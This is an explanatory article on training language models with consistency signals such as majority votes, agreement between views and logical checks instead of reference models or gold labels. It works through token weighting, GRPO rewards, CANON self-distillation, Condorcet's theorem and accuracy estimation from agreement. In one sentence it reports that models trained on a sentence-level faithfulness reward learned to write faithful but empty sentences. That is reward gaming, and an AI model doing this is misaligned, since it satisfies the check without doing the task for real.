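# Training language models on consistency checks instead of a reference model: logical tests and agreement between views as stand-ins for truth

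## Training priorities and the limits of a reference model

Consistency-based training selects or rewards a language model's training text according to whether several statements or answers are consistent with each other. A developer who wants a model to learn true things usually needs either a supply of correct answers or a second, trusted model that can pick out good training text. Both are expensive, and both tend to be unavailable for hard questions. Checking whether two answers contradict each other takes less work and requires no answer key, so it can be used even on questions that nobody has answered yet. Whether consistency tracks truth well enough to train on is a separate and harder question.

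The form of the idea discussed here is recent. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) proposed it as a direction for future work in their position paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They were working on how much each word of the training data should count in fine-tuning, and the proposal is hard to follow without understanding that problem.

### How much each token counts

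A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the model on a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In both stages training lowers the negative log-likelihood. For the token xₜ at position t, the loss is

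ℓ(xₜ) = −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives, after reading everything before position t, to the token that actually comes next in the example. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, one with probability 0.14 a loss of about 2, and one with probability 0.018 a loss of about 4. Ordinary fine-tuning averages these losses over the responses and changes the model's parameters to bring the average down.

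Even this recipe contains a weighting. As Pang, Di and colleagues set out in *Token Cleaning* (2025), fine-tuning gives every prompt token a label of 0 and every response token a label of 1, since the model only has to learn to write the responses. Shen and colleagues generalise the labels to a priority function, Φ, which gives each token in its context a number and multiplies the token's loss by it:

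L = Σₜ Φ(xₜ) · ℓ(xₜ)

Setting Φ to 1 for every token gives ordinary training. A value above 1 increases a token's effect on the update. At 0, the token still serves as context for later tokens but has no effect of its own on the update. A negative value lowers the token's probability, which some methods use to make a model unlearn things. Shen and colleagues call the method hard selection if Φ can only be 0 or 1, and soft reweighting if it varies continuously. They judge hard selection to be cruder but less sensitive to errors in Φ, because continuous scaling can amplify those errors.

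In theory, the right Φ for a token in a given context is the frequency with which a perfectly accurate author would write it there, divided by its frequency in the actual training data. Training on data reweighted this way would amount to training on the perfect author's text. Nobody knows how often such an author would write each token, so every practical method replaces Φ with a stand-in that a computer can calculate, and the methods differ mainly in which stand-in they use.

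### How a reference model sets the priority

Most later work measures itself against the stand-in from *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (2024), in which Lin, Gou and colleagues introduced the Rho-1 family of models. They first tracked the loss of individual tokens as TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. About half of the tokens (51%) had a low loss throughout, so the model had already learnt them. The loss stayed high for another 11% and rose for 12%. It fell clearly for only 26%, which suggested that most of the training effort was going to tokens that the model had already learnt or could not learn.

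To find the useful quarter in advance, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model, meaning a second model whose likelihoods decide what the first should learn from. It started from the same base model and trained on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. They then scored every token in the large, noisy corpus by its excess loss:

E(xₜ) = ℓ(xₜ) − r(xₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss of the model being trained and r is the reference model's loss on the same token. The procedure ranks the tokens in a batch by E, sets Φ to 1 for the top k percent and 0 for the rest, and averages the loss over the tokens it keeps. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

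Four tokens are enough to see what the rule does. Suppose it keeps half of them.

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

The model trains on A and D, with an average loss of 3.0. B drops out because the model already predicts it well. C has the highest loss, so a rule that picked the hardest tokens would have taken it first. But the reference model's loss on C is just as high, which the rule treats as a sign of noise, such as a typo or an arbitrary name. The subtraction is older than Rho-1. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) applied it to whole training examples, using a model trained on held-out data, for the same purpose of skipping redundant and noisy data.

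The position paper appears to have the subtraction in Rho-1's rule backwards. In their summary table of methods, Shen and colleagues give the rule as Φ = 1 where the current model's loss is *lower* than the reference model's, which would keep only C of the four tokens above. The formula used here comes from Lin and colleagues' paper, and Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) restate it with the same sign in *ssToken*.

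The method worked very well in continued pretraining on raw web pages, where much of the text is junk. After the same 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, TinyLlama averaged 21.6% on nine benchmarks with ordinary training and 38.1% with selection. For Mistral-7B the figures were 55.8% and 66.2%. Fine-tuning data is cleaner, and the gains there are smaller and less dependable. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 50,000 curated examples, using a reference model trained on 10,000 of them. Rho-1's rule raised the average benchmark score of Llama-3.2-3B from 49.9 to 51.5 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7 to 58.6, but slightly lowered that of Mistral-7B, from 54.1 to 53.6. Qin and colleagues found a larger loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 58.5 with Rho-1's rule and 59.7 when trained on every token. Dropping the same share of tokens at random did marginally better than the rule,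 at 58.7. Papers still compare against the method, for instance *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (September 2026), which is about choosing tokens for instruction tuning.

### What the score takes for granted

Excess loss compares the probabilities that two models assign to a token, but it doesn't measure whether the token is correct. Pang and colleagues point out that the same difference in loss can be read in two opposite ways. Someone who trusts the token can use the difference to grade the models, since the better model should assign a good token a higher probability, while someone who trusts the reference model can use it to grade the token. Selection methods trust the reference model, so their scores are only as reliable as that model.

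In an appendix to their position paper, Shen and colleagues argue against current priority functions, first because confidence does not reliably indicate correctness. They say that models produce "confident hallucinations", false statements whose tokens have a low loss, and that a priority function that rewards confidence will reinforce them. Among the works they cite for this is *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024), which mainly presents a training method that puts extra weight on named entities and high-attention words. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem more directly, using prompts built to induce errors. In about 20% of the wrong answers Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to questions it could otherwise answer, the first token had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is a loss of about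 0.1 or less.

Reinforcing errors is a real problem, but it affects methods that weight a token by a teacher model's confidence more than it affects Rho-1. Rho-1 scores a token by its excess loss, which can never exceed its current loss because the reference model's loss cannot fall below zero. A falsehood to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 therefore scores at most about 0.1. Rho-1 discards it, as it does token B, so the model gets no extra push towards the error.

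Rho-1 can fail when the reference model is wrong. Suppose a training example correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, but both models put nearly all their probability on Sydney. "Canberra" then has a high loss under both, like token C, so the rule discards the one token that would have corrected the mistake. Now suppose the example wrongly gives Sydney, and only the reference model has learned that misconception. "Sydney" then has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the reference, like token A, so the rule ranks it at the top. The losses alone can't distinguish a typo from a fact that both models get wrong, or a useful token from a common error that the reference model has learned.

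This leads to Shen and colleagues' second point, which they call the reference bottleneck: the model in training "cannot easily surpass the discernment capability of the teacher". If this means that the trained model can't outperform its reference model, it is wrong. Lin and colleagues ran a version without curated data. Their reference model was TinyLlama after ordinary training on the whole mathematical corpus, and they scored tokens by that model's loss and the uncertainty of its predictions instead of by excess loss. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trained on the selected tokens averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for the reference model. In Pang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, models trained on selected tokens also beat their reference model for two of three base models.

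A stronger reference model does not reliably help. When Pang and colleagues switched the reference for a 3-billion-parameter model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new reference was far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (68.2 against 56.9), but the model trained on its selections scored about the same as before (57.0 against 57.1). On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test where the new reference was weak, the trained model's score fell from 53.6 to 39.4. Pang and colleagues guess, but did not test, that the stronger model was no better on the kind of text in the training pool.

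The bottleneck makes more sense as a limit on the sorting of tokens. Pang and colleagues give it a mathematical form. If η is the share of tokens whose keep-or-drop label is wrong, and M is the number of tokens, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model's error is at most

η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

Adding data shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, because a fixed reference model makes the same mistakes however many tokens it processes. The theorem assumes that tokens are independent draws, which is false for real text. It also gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the error must stay above η. But it does reflect Shen and colleagues' concern that no amount of extra data removes mistakes in the sorting.

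Their third point is the distinction underlying the other two, between *statistical* priority, which is what is easy or hard for a model, and *veridical* priority, which is what is correct. Loss, entropy and excess loss all measure statistical priority. So do newer selectors that don't use a reference model, such as Qin and colleagues' ssToken, which compares the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself.

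### The proposed remedy

One way to get veridical priority is to use a source of truth outside the model. A gold label is an answer known to be correct from such a source, for example a verified solution to a maths problem. Shen and colleagues accept that external signals, such as factuality labels and the results of running code, break the circle in which a model learns from its own confidence. They also note that these signals require curation, depend on particular domains, and sometimes need an oracle. They would prefer a reference-free signal, a score that tracks the truth but is computed without a reference model or gold labels.

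They suggest a source for such a signal in part of one sentence, writing that future work must develop scalable verification without a reference model, "potentially leveraging logical consistency checks or multi-view consistency". The paper contains no algorithm or experiment for this idea. They hope such verification would let a model find useful training signals beyond its present abilities, and they connect this with weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor.

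A consistency check tests whether several outputs can all be true together or whether they agree. Logical tests look for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 91 divisible by 7?", at least one answer is false, which is clear without any outside knowledge of 91. Agreement tests compare views, which are different presentations of the same question or different routes to its answer. A model might solve a problem once in prose and once by writing a program, or answer two wordings of the same question, or two different models might each attempt it. Matching results count in the answer's favour.

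A contradiction proves that something is wrong, though not which claim. Agreement proves nothing by itself, since a model can give the same false answer every time. In the main text, Shen and colleagues warn of a "blind leading the blind" failure, in which training reinforces hallucinations that have low entropy or high internal consistency. Yet in the appendix they suggest consistency as a possible remedy. The two passages are compatible only if some kinds of consistency are much harder for a false answer to achieve than others, and they do not discuss which kinds.

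A consistency check gives a result for a claim or a whole answer, while Φ requires a number for every token. Shen and colleagues also do not explain how to convert the first into the second.

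## How a check becomes a training weight

The simplest way to turn the result of a check into token weights is to give every token in an answer the same weight. Most methods that train on consistency do this, and they differ mainly in how they treat answers that fail.

Suppose we ask a model eight times how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the correct answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Five attempts give 46. Two don't subtract the shared numbers and give 52, and one wrongly includes 100 and gives 47. Without an answer key, a training method can use only this split of five, two and one.

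### Filtering, pseudo-labels and preferences

A filter computes the share of attempts that gave the majority answer, 46, which here is five out of eight. If the share is below a threshold, the filter drops the question. Otherwise it keeps the five solutions that end in 46, and the model is fine-tuned on them as if a person had written them. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, a model-produced label that training treats as correct. The priority function Φ is then 1 for every token of the five solutions and 0 for every token of the other three.

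*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) compared several of these routes on the same 83 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Before training, Qwen3-4B got 66.0% of its attempts right. The filter, with a threshold of one half, kept 56 problems and 1,661 solutions, and fine-tuning on them raised accuracy only to 66.5%. The model had written all those solutions itself, so it probably had little to learn from them.

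The preference route trains the model on pairs of answers, making one answer more likely relative to the other. In Gkountouras and colleagues' version, the preferred answer comes from the largest group and the rejected one from the smallest, and pairs with a wider vote margin count for more. For the example question, the pair would be a 46 and the 47, so the more common mistake, 52, would go uncorrected. This route also needs disagreement, but not too much of it. Of the 83 problems, 44 had unanimous answers and 27 had no sufficiently large majority, which left 12 pairs. Accuracy ended at 66.4%, but 12 pairs are too few to say much about the method.

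Some researchers build the check into the loss. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) added a term that grows when a model's predictions for a missing word differ between paraphrases of a sentence. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) took a similar approach using logical rules that connect facts. This suits single-word answers, but it's less clear how to apply it to a page of reasoning.

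### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses all eight answers, including the ones that lose the vote. The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples n answers to a question, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean score. An older algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a second network called a critic, which is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that expense by using the group as its own baseline. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also divide by the group's standard deviation, so that the advantage of answer i with reward rᵢ is

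Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the reward is 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, the eight attempts have a mean reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48.

| Final answer | Attempts | Φ under filtering | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 5 | 1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.77 |
| 52 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.29 |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.29 |

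The update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage of its answer. The advantage acts as a signed Φ, so training makes the five solutions more likely and the other three less likely. GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, and it can penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model. It then samples new answers and repeats the process.

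If all eight attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Unless a method adds a rule against weak majorities, dividing by the standard deviation also gives each winning answer its largest advantage when the fewest attempts support it. A winning answer gets +0.38 if seven of the eight attempts agree, but +1.73 if only two agree and the other six all differ. If five attempts had ended in 52, the same arithmetic would have trained the model away from the correct answer.

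### Which scores contain a consistency check

GRPO works with any score. A verified reward comes from comparing each answer with a gold label or running a program against tests. The reference-free scores use no such outside evidence, but many don't check consistency either.

Certainty rewards give an answer a higher score when the model is more confident in it. One version rewards low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens. Another rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from one that makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, averaged over the answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) replaced the external reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Because the score is an average, an answer can score well even if the model was very unsure of a few tokens, as *Learning to Reason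 with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out. Neither reward compares one answer with another, so a confidently written solution ending in 47 could score higher than all five that end in 46.

Unlike a plain certainty score, semantic entropy includes a consistency check. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The split of five, two and one has an entropy of about 0.90 using natural logarithms, and a unanimous vote has an entropy of zero.

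ssToken, the selector that compares a model with its own earlier checkpoint, has no consistency check. Qin and colleagues score a token by how much its loss has fallen:

REL(xₜ) = ℓ_earlier(xₜ) − ℓ_current(xₜ)

One method rescales the drop in a token's loss between two checkpoints, averages it with a measure of how strongly the token attends to the prompt, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens. A token therefore scores highly if the model has been getting better at predicting it, which can happen as easily with a falsehood as with a fact. The two checkpoints are identical at the start of training, so early loss comparisons are nearly useless.

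*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checks how consistently language models rate a training example, not whether the example is true. The models rate each example from 1 to 5 under five wordings of the rating request. The average score is then divided by 1 plus 0.2 times the standard deviation, so an example with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 ends up with about 3.3. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on the top-scoring fifth of a 52,000-example dataset gave an average benchmark score of 36.2, compared with 34.1 for the whole dataset. However, a fluent false answer can get high ratings under all five wordings.

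SelectIT also relies on more than the model being trained. Liu and colleagues combine ratings from the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, weighted by parameter count. The largest model therefore supplies about 78% of the weight, even when the smallest is being trained, so it effectively serves as a reference model. SelectIT keeps or drops whole examples, although Shen and colleagues list it with methods that prune data token by token.

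### From answers to tokens

SelectIT uses a check but doesn't weight individual tokens, while ssToken weights tokens without a check. Combining a check with token weights is difficult because a vote doesn't identify which part of a solution deserves the credit. The two attempts that ended in 52 had the correct counts of 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but GRPO gives those steps the same −1.29 as the step that left out the subtraction. It also spreads the reward for a good answer over hedges, filler and repeated phrases, which dilutes the signal, according to *Video-FLAIR* (2026).

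One response is to check smaller pieces of reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used an outside model to test whether each sentence of a model's reasoning was faithful to the source text, and gave every token in that sentence a reward of +1 or −1. Models then learned to write faithful sentences that added nothing, so the method also had to penalise those. *DC-W2S* (2026) used agreement to judge single reasoning steps in biology. Several weak labellers marked each step as good or bad, and their level of agreement helped determine how much to trust the label when training a step-level reward model.

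*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to give separate rewards for reasoning steps. The scores came from a language-model judge, rules about intermediate values, or entropy, and none gave a useful learning signal with any of three model sizes on two datasets. A plausible score for algebra steps also looked very different from one for logical inference, which suggests that a general check would be hard to design.

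*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to weighting tokens by a logical test. It uses a model that predicts whether a cited passage supports a sentence, then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each token contributed to that prediction. In a sentence about which actor played a character in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name gets a high weight and words like "of" get a low one. The training loss multiplies each token's loss by its weight. The method rescales the weights within each sentence to run from 0 to 1, so they only show which words are important, and a separate filter decides whether the answer is good enough to train on. Together, the weights and filter raised citation scores by an average of 15.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

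This method depends on an outside model and on retrieved passages, so it isn't reference-free. An earlier method, from *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), lowers the probability of every token in a contradicting sentence but needs a dataset with human-labelled contradictions. No published method appears to weight individual tokens by a logical test without outside help of this kind.

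### Showing the model a majority solution

Agreement has got further than logic here, thanks to a trick for turning a fact about the final answer into a number for each token. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, put the correct answer into the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. The probability that this copy gives to a token becomes the token's Φ. Bayes' rule shows what the hint does:

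p(xₜ | context, answer) = p(xₜ | context) × p(answer | context, xₜ) / p(answer | context)

The fraction measures how much the token changes the chance of reaching the answer. Suppose a solution to the example question has reached "33 + 19 = 52", and the next word is equally likely to be "minus" or "so". The model reaches 46 nine times in ten after "minus" and one time in ten after "so", which makes the chance one half before the next word is chosen. The fraction is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "minus" and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "so". Giving the copy the answer 46 therefore moves the probability of "minus" from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of "so" from 0.5 to 0.1. A filler word that doesn't affect the result keeps its old probability.

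The rule is exact only if the model treats an answer in its prompt the same way as an answer it is about to reach, which real models may not do. The weight also still includes the token's original probability, so a crucial but unlikely word can get a small weight, and the answer itself comes from a gold label.

CANON, the method that Gkountouras and colleagues proposed in July 2026, replaces the gold label with a vote. The model writes 32 solutions to each question. CANON takes the solutions that reach the majority answer, picks the one with the highest average token log-probability, and puts it into the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. The prompt describes it as "a correct solution to this problem", although nobody has checked it. The frozen copy then computes a next-token probability distribution at every position in all 32 solutions. The model in training, whose prompt contains only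 the question, learns to match those distributions on the same solutions. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and can't exceed log 2, so no single token can dominate the loss.

The frozen copy is a reference model by the definition used so far, since its likelihoods set the targets. CANON removes the need for that model to contain more knowledge than the one in training. The two start with the same parameters and differ only in the hint.

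On the 83 AMC problems, CANON raised accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5% in 1.2 GPU-hours, while a majority-vote reward reached 70.3% in 8.1 hours. Conditioning the copy on a solution checked against the gold answer, instead of on the majority solution, gave 76.9%, only slightly more. GRPO with gold labels reached 79.6% but took 19.2 hours, and its difference from CANON was not statistically significant. These scores are on the same problems used for training, though CANON did not use their answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition not used in this training, CANON raised accuracy from 32.5% to 39.5%. Gkountouras and colleagues also ran CANON on seven models and five benchmarks, and accuracy rose in 34 of 35 cases.

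Their ablations show what the hint contributes:

| What the frozen copy sees | Accuracy on AMC | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| The majority answer alone | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| A majority solution to a different problem | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| A majority solution to this problem | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A solution checked against the gold answer | 76.9 | 62.5 |

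GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen models sometimes improve even when trained on random rewards, so it matters that their scores barely changed with the placeholder. The majority answer alone helped no more than a solution to some other problem, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning in the solution. This is surprising because the Bayes calculation suggests the answer should help more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same majority solutions gave only 67.4% on AMC, which suggests that how the solutions are used in training matters at least as much as the vote.

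The losing answers are useful too. When Gkountouras and colleagues left them out of the training text, accuracy on AMC fell from 76.5% to 73.0%. In CANON, a solution that ends in the losing answer 52 still gets token-by-token guidance on where it went wrong. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used a similar hint and added a mild penalty if a minority solution became more likely than it had been at the start. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five competition benchmarks rose from 29.7% to 34.4% with the hint alone and to 36.1% with the penalty added. A hint from gold solutions gave 35.8%.

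Researchers disagree about whether to drop questions with weak majorities. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) drops them. It uses a copy of the model that can read a source document, and keeps a question only if at least four of that copy's eight answers agree. One of its two losses weights each token by its log-probability with the document minus its log-probability without it. This is Rho-1's excess loss with the document reader as the reference model. Most of the gain, however, came from the other loss, plain fine-tuning on the document reader's solutions. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 46% to 62%, and Stein and colleagues credit the agreement rule for doing better than training on every solution. In CANON, by contrast, dropping questions with a majority below one half cut accuracy on AMC from 76.5% to 72.1%. The rule removed useful questions, since those on which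 only 20% to 40% of attempts agreed were among the ones that gained most.

Gkountouras and colleagues also sorted 1,493 results from three models by whether the most common answer before training was right and whether at least half the attempts gave it. When that answer was right but came from less than half the attempts, accuracy rose by 21.5 points. When it was right and came from at least half, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When it was wrong and came from less than half, accuracy still rose by 2.6 points. In the remaining 41 cases, at least half the attempts agreed on a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. In those cases the frozen copy gets a wrong solution labeled correct, and the model learns to follow that copy on all 32 attempts, including any that were right.

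## When agreement is evidence of truth

Training on a majority answer makes sense only if agreement makes an answer more likely to be correct. Bayes' rule shows when it does, and is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new report multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

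### Two sources

Suppose a yes/no question has two equally likely answers, and two sources are each right 70% of the time. If the first source says yes, the probability that yes is correct rises from 50% to 70%. If the second also says yes, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to 84.5%. This is because both sources are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time and are right in 49/58 of those cases.

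Two wrong sources always agree on a yes/no question, because there is only one wrong answer. With ten equally likely wrong answers, they pick the same one only a tenth of the time. False agreement then falls from 9% to 0.9%, and an agreeing pair is right 98.2% of the time. For sources with accuracy a and m equally likely wrong answers,

P(correct | agree) = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²/m)

This probability is higher than a whenever the sources do better than random guessing, which has an accuracy of 1/(m + 1). Even bad sources can therefore be useful on open-ended questions. Suppose each source is right 20% of the time and there are ten wrong answers. When two sources agree, they are right 38% of the time, and when three agree, they are right 61% of the time. On a yes/no question, two such sources that agreed would be right only 6% of the time.

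Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. In the earlier example of counting multiples of 3 or 5, forgetting to subtract the multiples of both is an easy mistake that always gives 52. If nearly all errors led to 52, the 98.2% figure would drop back towards 84.5%, however many other wrong answers were possible.

Independence matters even more. Suppose the second source sometimes copies the first instead of working out its own answer.

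| How often the second source copies | Agreeing pair is right, yes/no question | Agreeing pair is right, ten wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.5% | 98.2% |
| Half the time | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| Always | 70% | 70% |

Copying half the time removes most of the advantage of having many possible wrong answers, because a copied mistake matches the original no matter how many alternatives there were.

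When sources sometimes copy each other, agreement among more of them can be weaker evidence of truth. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time. On half of all yes/no questions every source repeats the first one's answer, and on the other half they all answer independently. If three sources agree, they are right 76.1% of the time, compared with 74.2% for five and 70.8% for ten. Ten independent sources would seldom all agree, so when ten do agree, they were probably copying. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, 2015) gives an everyday example. If eight people out of ten agree on a political question and all eight belong to the same party, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of eight people who include someone from another party.

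In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) calls two reports independent if, once the truth of the matter is fixed, hearing one doesn't change the chance of the other. Good independent sources still agree often because they respond to the same facts. Their agreement is suspicious only when it is more frequent than their accuracy explains.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority is wrong more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches zero.

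With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

So voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. For voters who are right 40% of the time, the same sum gives 31.7%.

These are averages over all votes, and a particular vote can be much more or less reliable. Each voter on the winning side multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each on the losing side divides them by 1.5. A three-to-two vote is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as one voter alone. A four-to-one vote is right 77.1% of the time and a unanimous vote 88.4%. This is the reason for dropping questions with weak majorities.

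Condorcet's theorem doesn't guarantee that voting helps when the voters are several answers sampled from one language model, even if the model's average accuracy is above 50%. For a fixed model and question, the samples are independent. But the chance of a correct sample depends on the question, so one wrong sample suggests that this may be a question the model tends to get wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes/no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, the same as Condorcet's voters. With five samples per question, the majority is right 99.1% of the time on the first half and 16.3% on the second. The average is 57.7%, slightly worse than without voting, and with unlimited samples it would fall to 50%.

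Voting can work at lower accuracy on open-ended questions, because the correct answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives each wrong answer less than 30% of the time, the correct answer will win the vote given enough samples.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

All these calculations require the accuracy of each source, which is normally measured with gold labels. Under some conditions, though, it can be estimated from how often several sources agree. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), showed how to do this for binary classifiers, programs that answer a yes/no question about an input. Their main example was NELL, a system that learned from web text whether noun phrases named cities, animals, rivers and so on. One classifier used a phrase's spelling, such as whether it ended in "burgh",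 and another used the words around it, such as "mayor of". Co-training, an older method of learning from unlabelled data, uses the same sort of separate views.

Let eᵢ be the error rate of classifier i, and aᵢⱼ the share of inputs on which classifiers i and j agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

aᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − eⱼ) + eᵢeⱼ

which rearranges to

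(1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ) = 2aᵢⱼ − 1

Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 62%, and the second and third on 66%. The right-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only e₁:

(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36

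So 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6, and e₁ is either 0.2 or 0.8. If e₁ is 0.2, the other two error rates are 0.1 and 0.3. If e₁ is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.7.

Both sets of error rates fit the data perfectly. If every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the classifiers would still agree on exactly the same inputs, so no amount of unlabelled data can separate the two cases. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell rule out the second solution by assuming that every classifier does better than chance. Knowing this about any one classifier would be enough, because the equations link the three classifiers' error rates, and a small set of gold labels could show it.

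The ambiguity is mostly a problem for yes/no questions. With ten equally likely wrong answers, sources that were usually wrong would seldom agree, so independent mistakes could not explain frequent agreement. For two equally accurate sources, two different error rates can then produce the same rate of agreement only if both are above about 82%.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because they raise agreement, just as accuracy does. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong 30% of the time, and, as in the copying example, they all give the same answer on half the inputs and err independently on the rest. Each pair then agrees on 79% of inputs, and the formula estimates every error rate at about 12%. For three identical copies of a bad classifier, the estimate would be zero.

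NELL's designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently, but two of them made the same mistake many times as often as independence would predict. When Platanios, Blum and Mitchell applied the formula to three NELL classifiers, the estimates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some fell outside the possible range. They then dropped the independence assumption and treated the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as another unknown. This left more unknowns than equations, so they chose the solution in which errors were as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed. With all four classifiers, the average error of the estimates fell to 0.5 points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, it was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. The method works well when errors are only partly shared, but it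 would still give three identical copies of a classifier an error rate of zero.

Logical rules can supply some of the missing information. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, added mutual exclusion rules (nothing can be both a city and an animal) and subsumption rules (every cat is an animal) to the NELL problem. If a classifier labels a phrase a city and the phrase is really an animal, it has made an error. The true categories are unknown too, so the method estimates them together with the error rates. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and looks for the values that break the rules least.

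A rule like "not both" can remove the ambiguity between the two solutions, because swapping true and false can break it. Many phrases, such as "Tuesday", name neither a city nor an animal, so after the swap they would count as both, which the rule forbids. A rule that exactly one of two statements is true doesn't help, since it still holds after the swap. The most obvious consistency check, that a claim and its negation get opposite answers, is of this kind, so a model that got every claim and every negation wrong would pass it. According to the 2017 paper, constraints only sometimes settle the matter, so its method also includes a weak presumption that the classifiers are right.

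On seven mutually exclusive categories, the new method's estimates were off by a total of 0.152 across the classifiers, compared with 0.260 for the 2014 method and 0.238 for treating the majority vote as the truth. The logical rules may not account for all of this improvement, because the new method also beat the 2014 one on data without such rules, and the paper includes no test of the new method on the same data with and without them.

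### Coherence and truth in epistemology

Philosophers had discussed a more general form of the problem of the two solutions. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. A standard objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Olsson similarly notes that a novel can be more coherent than reality without being true.

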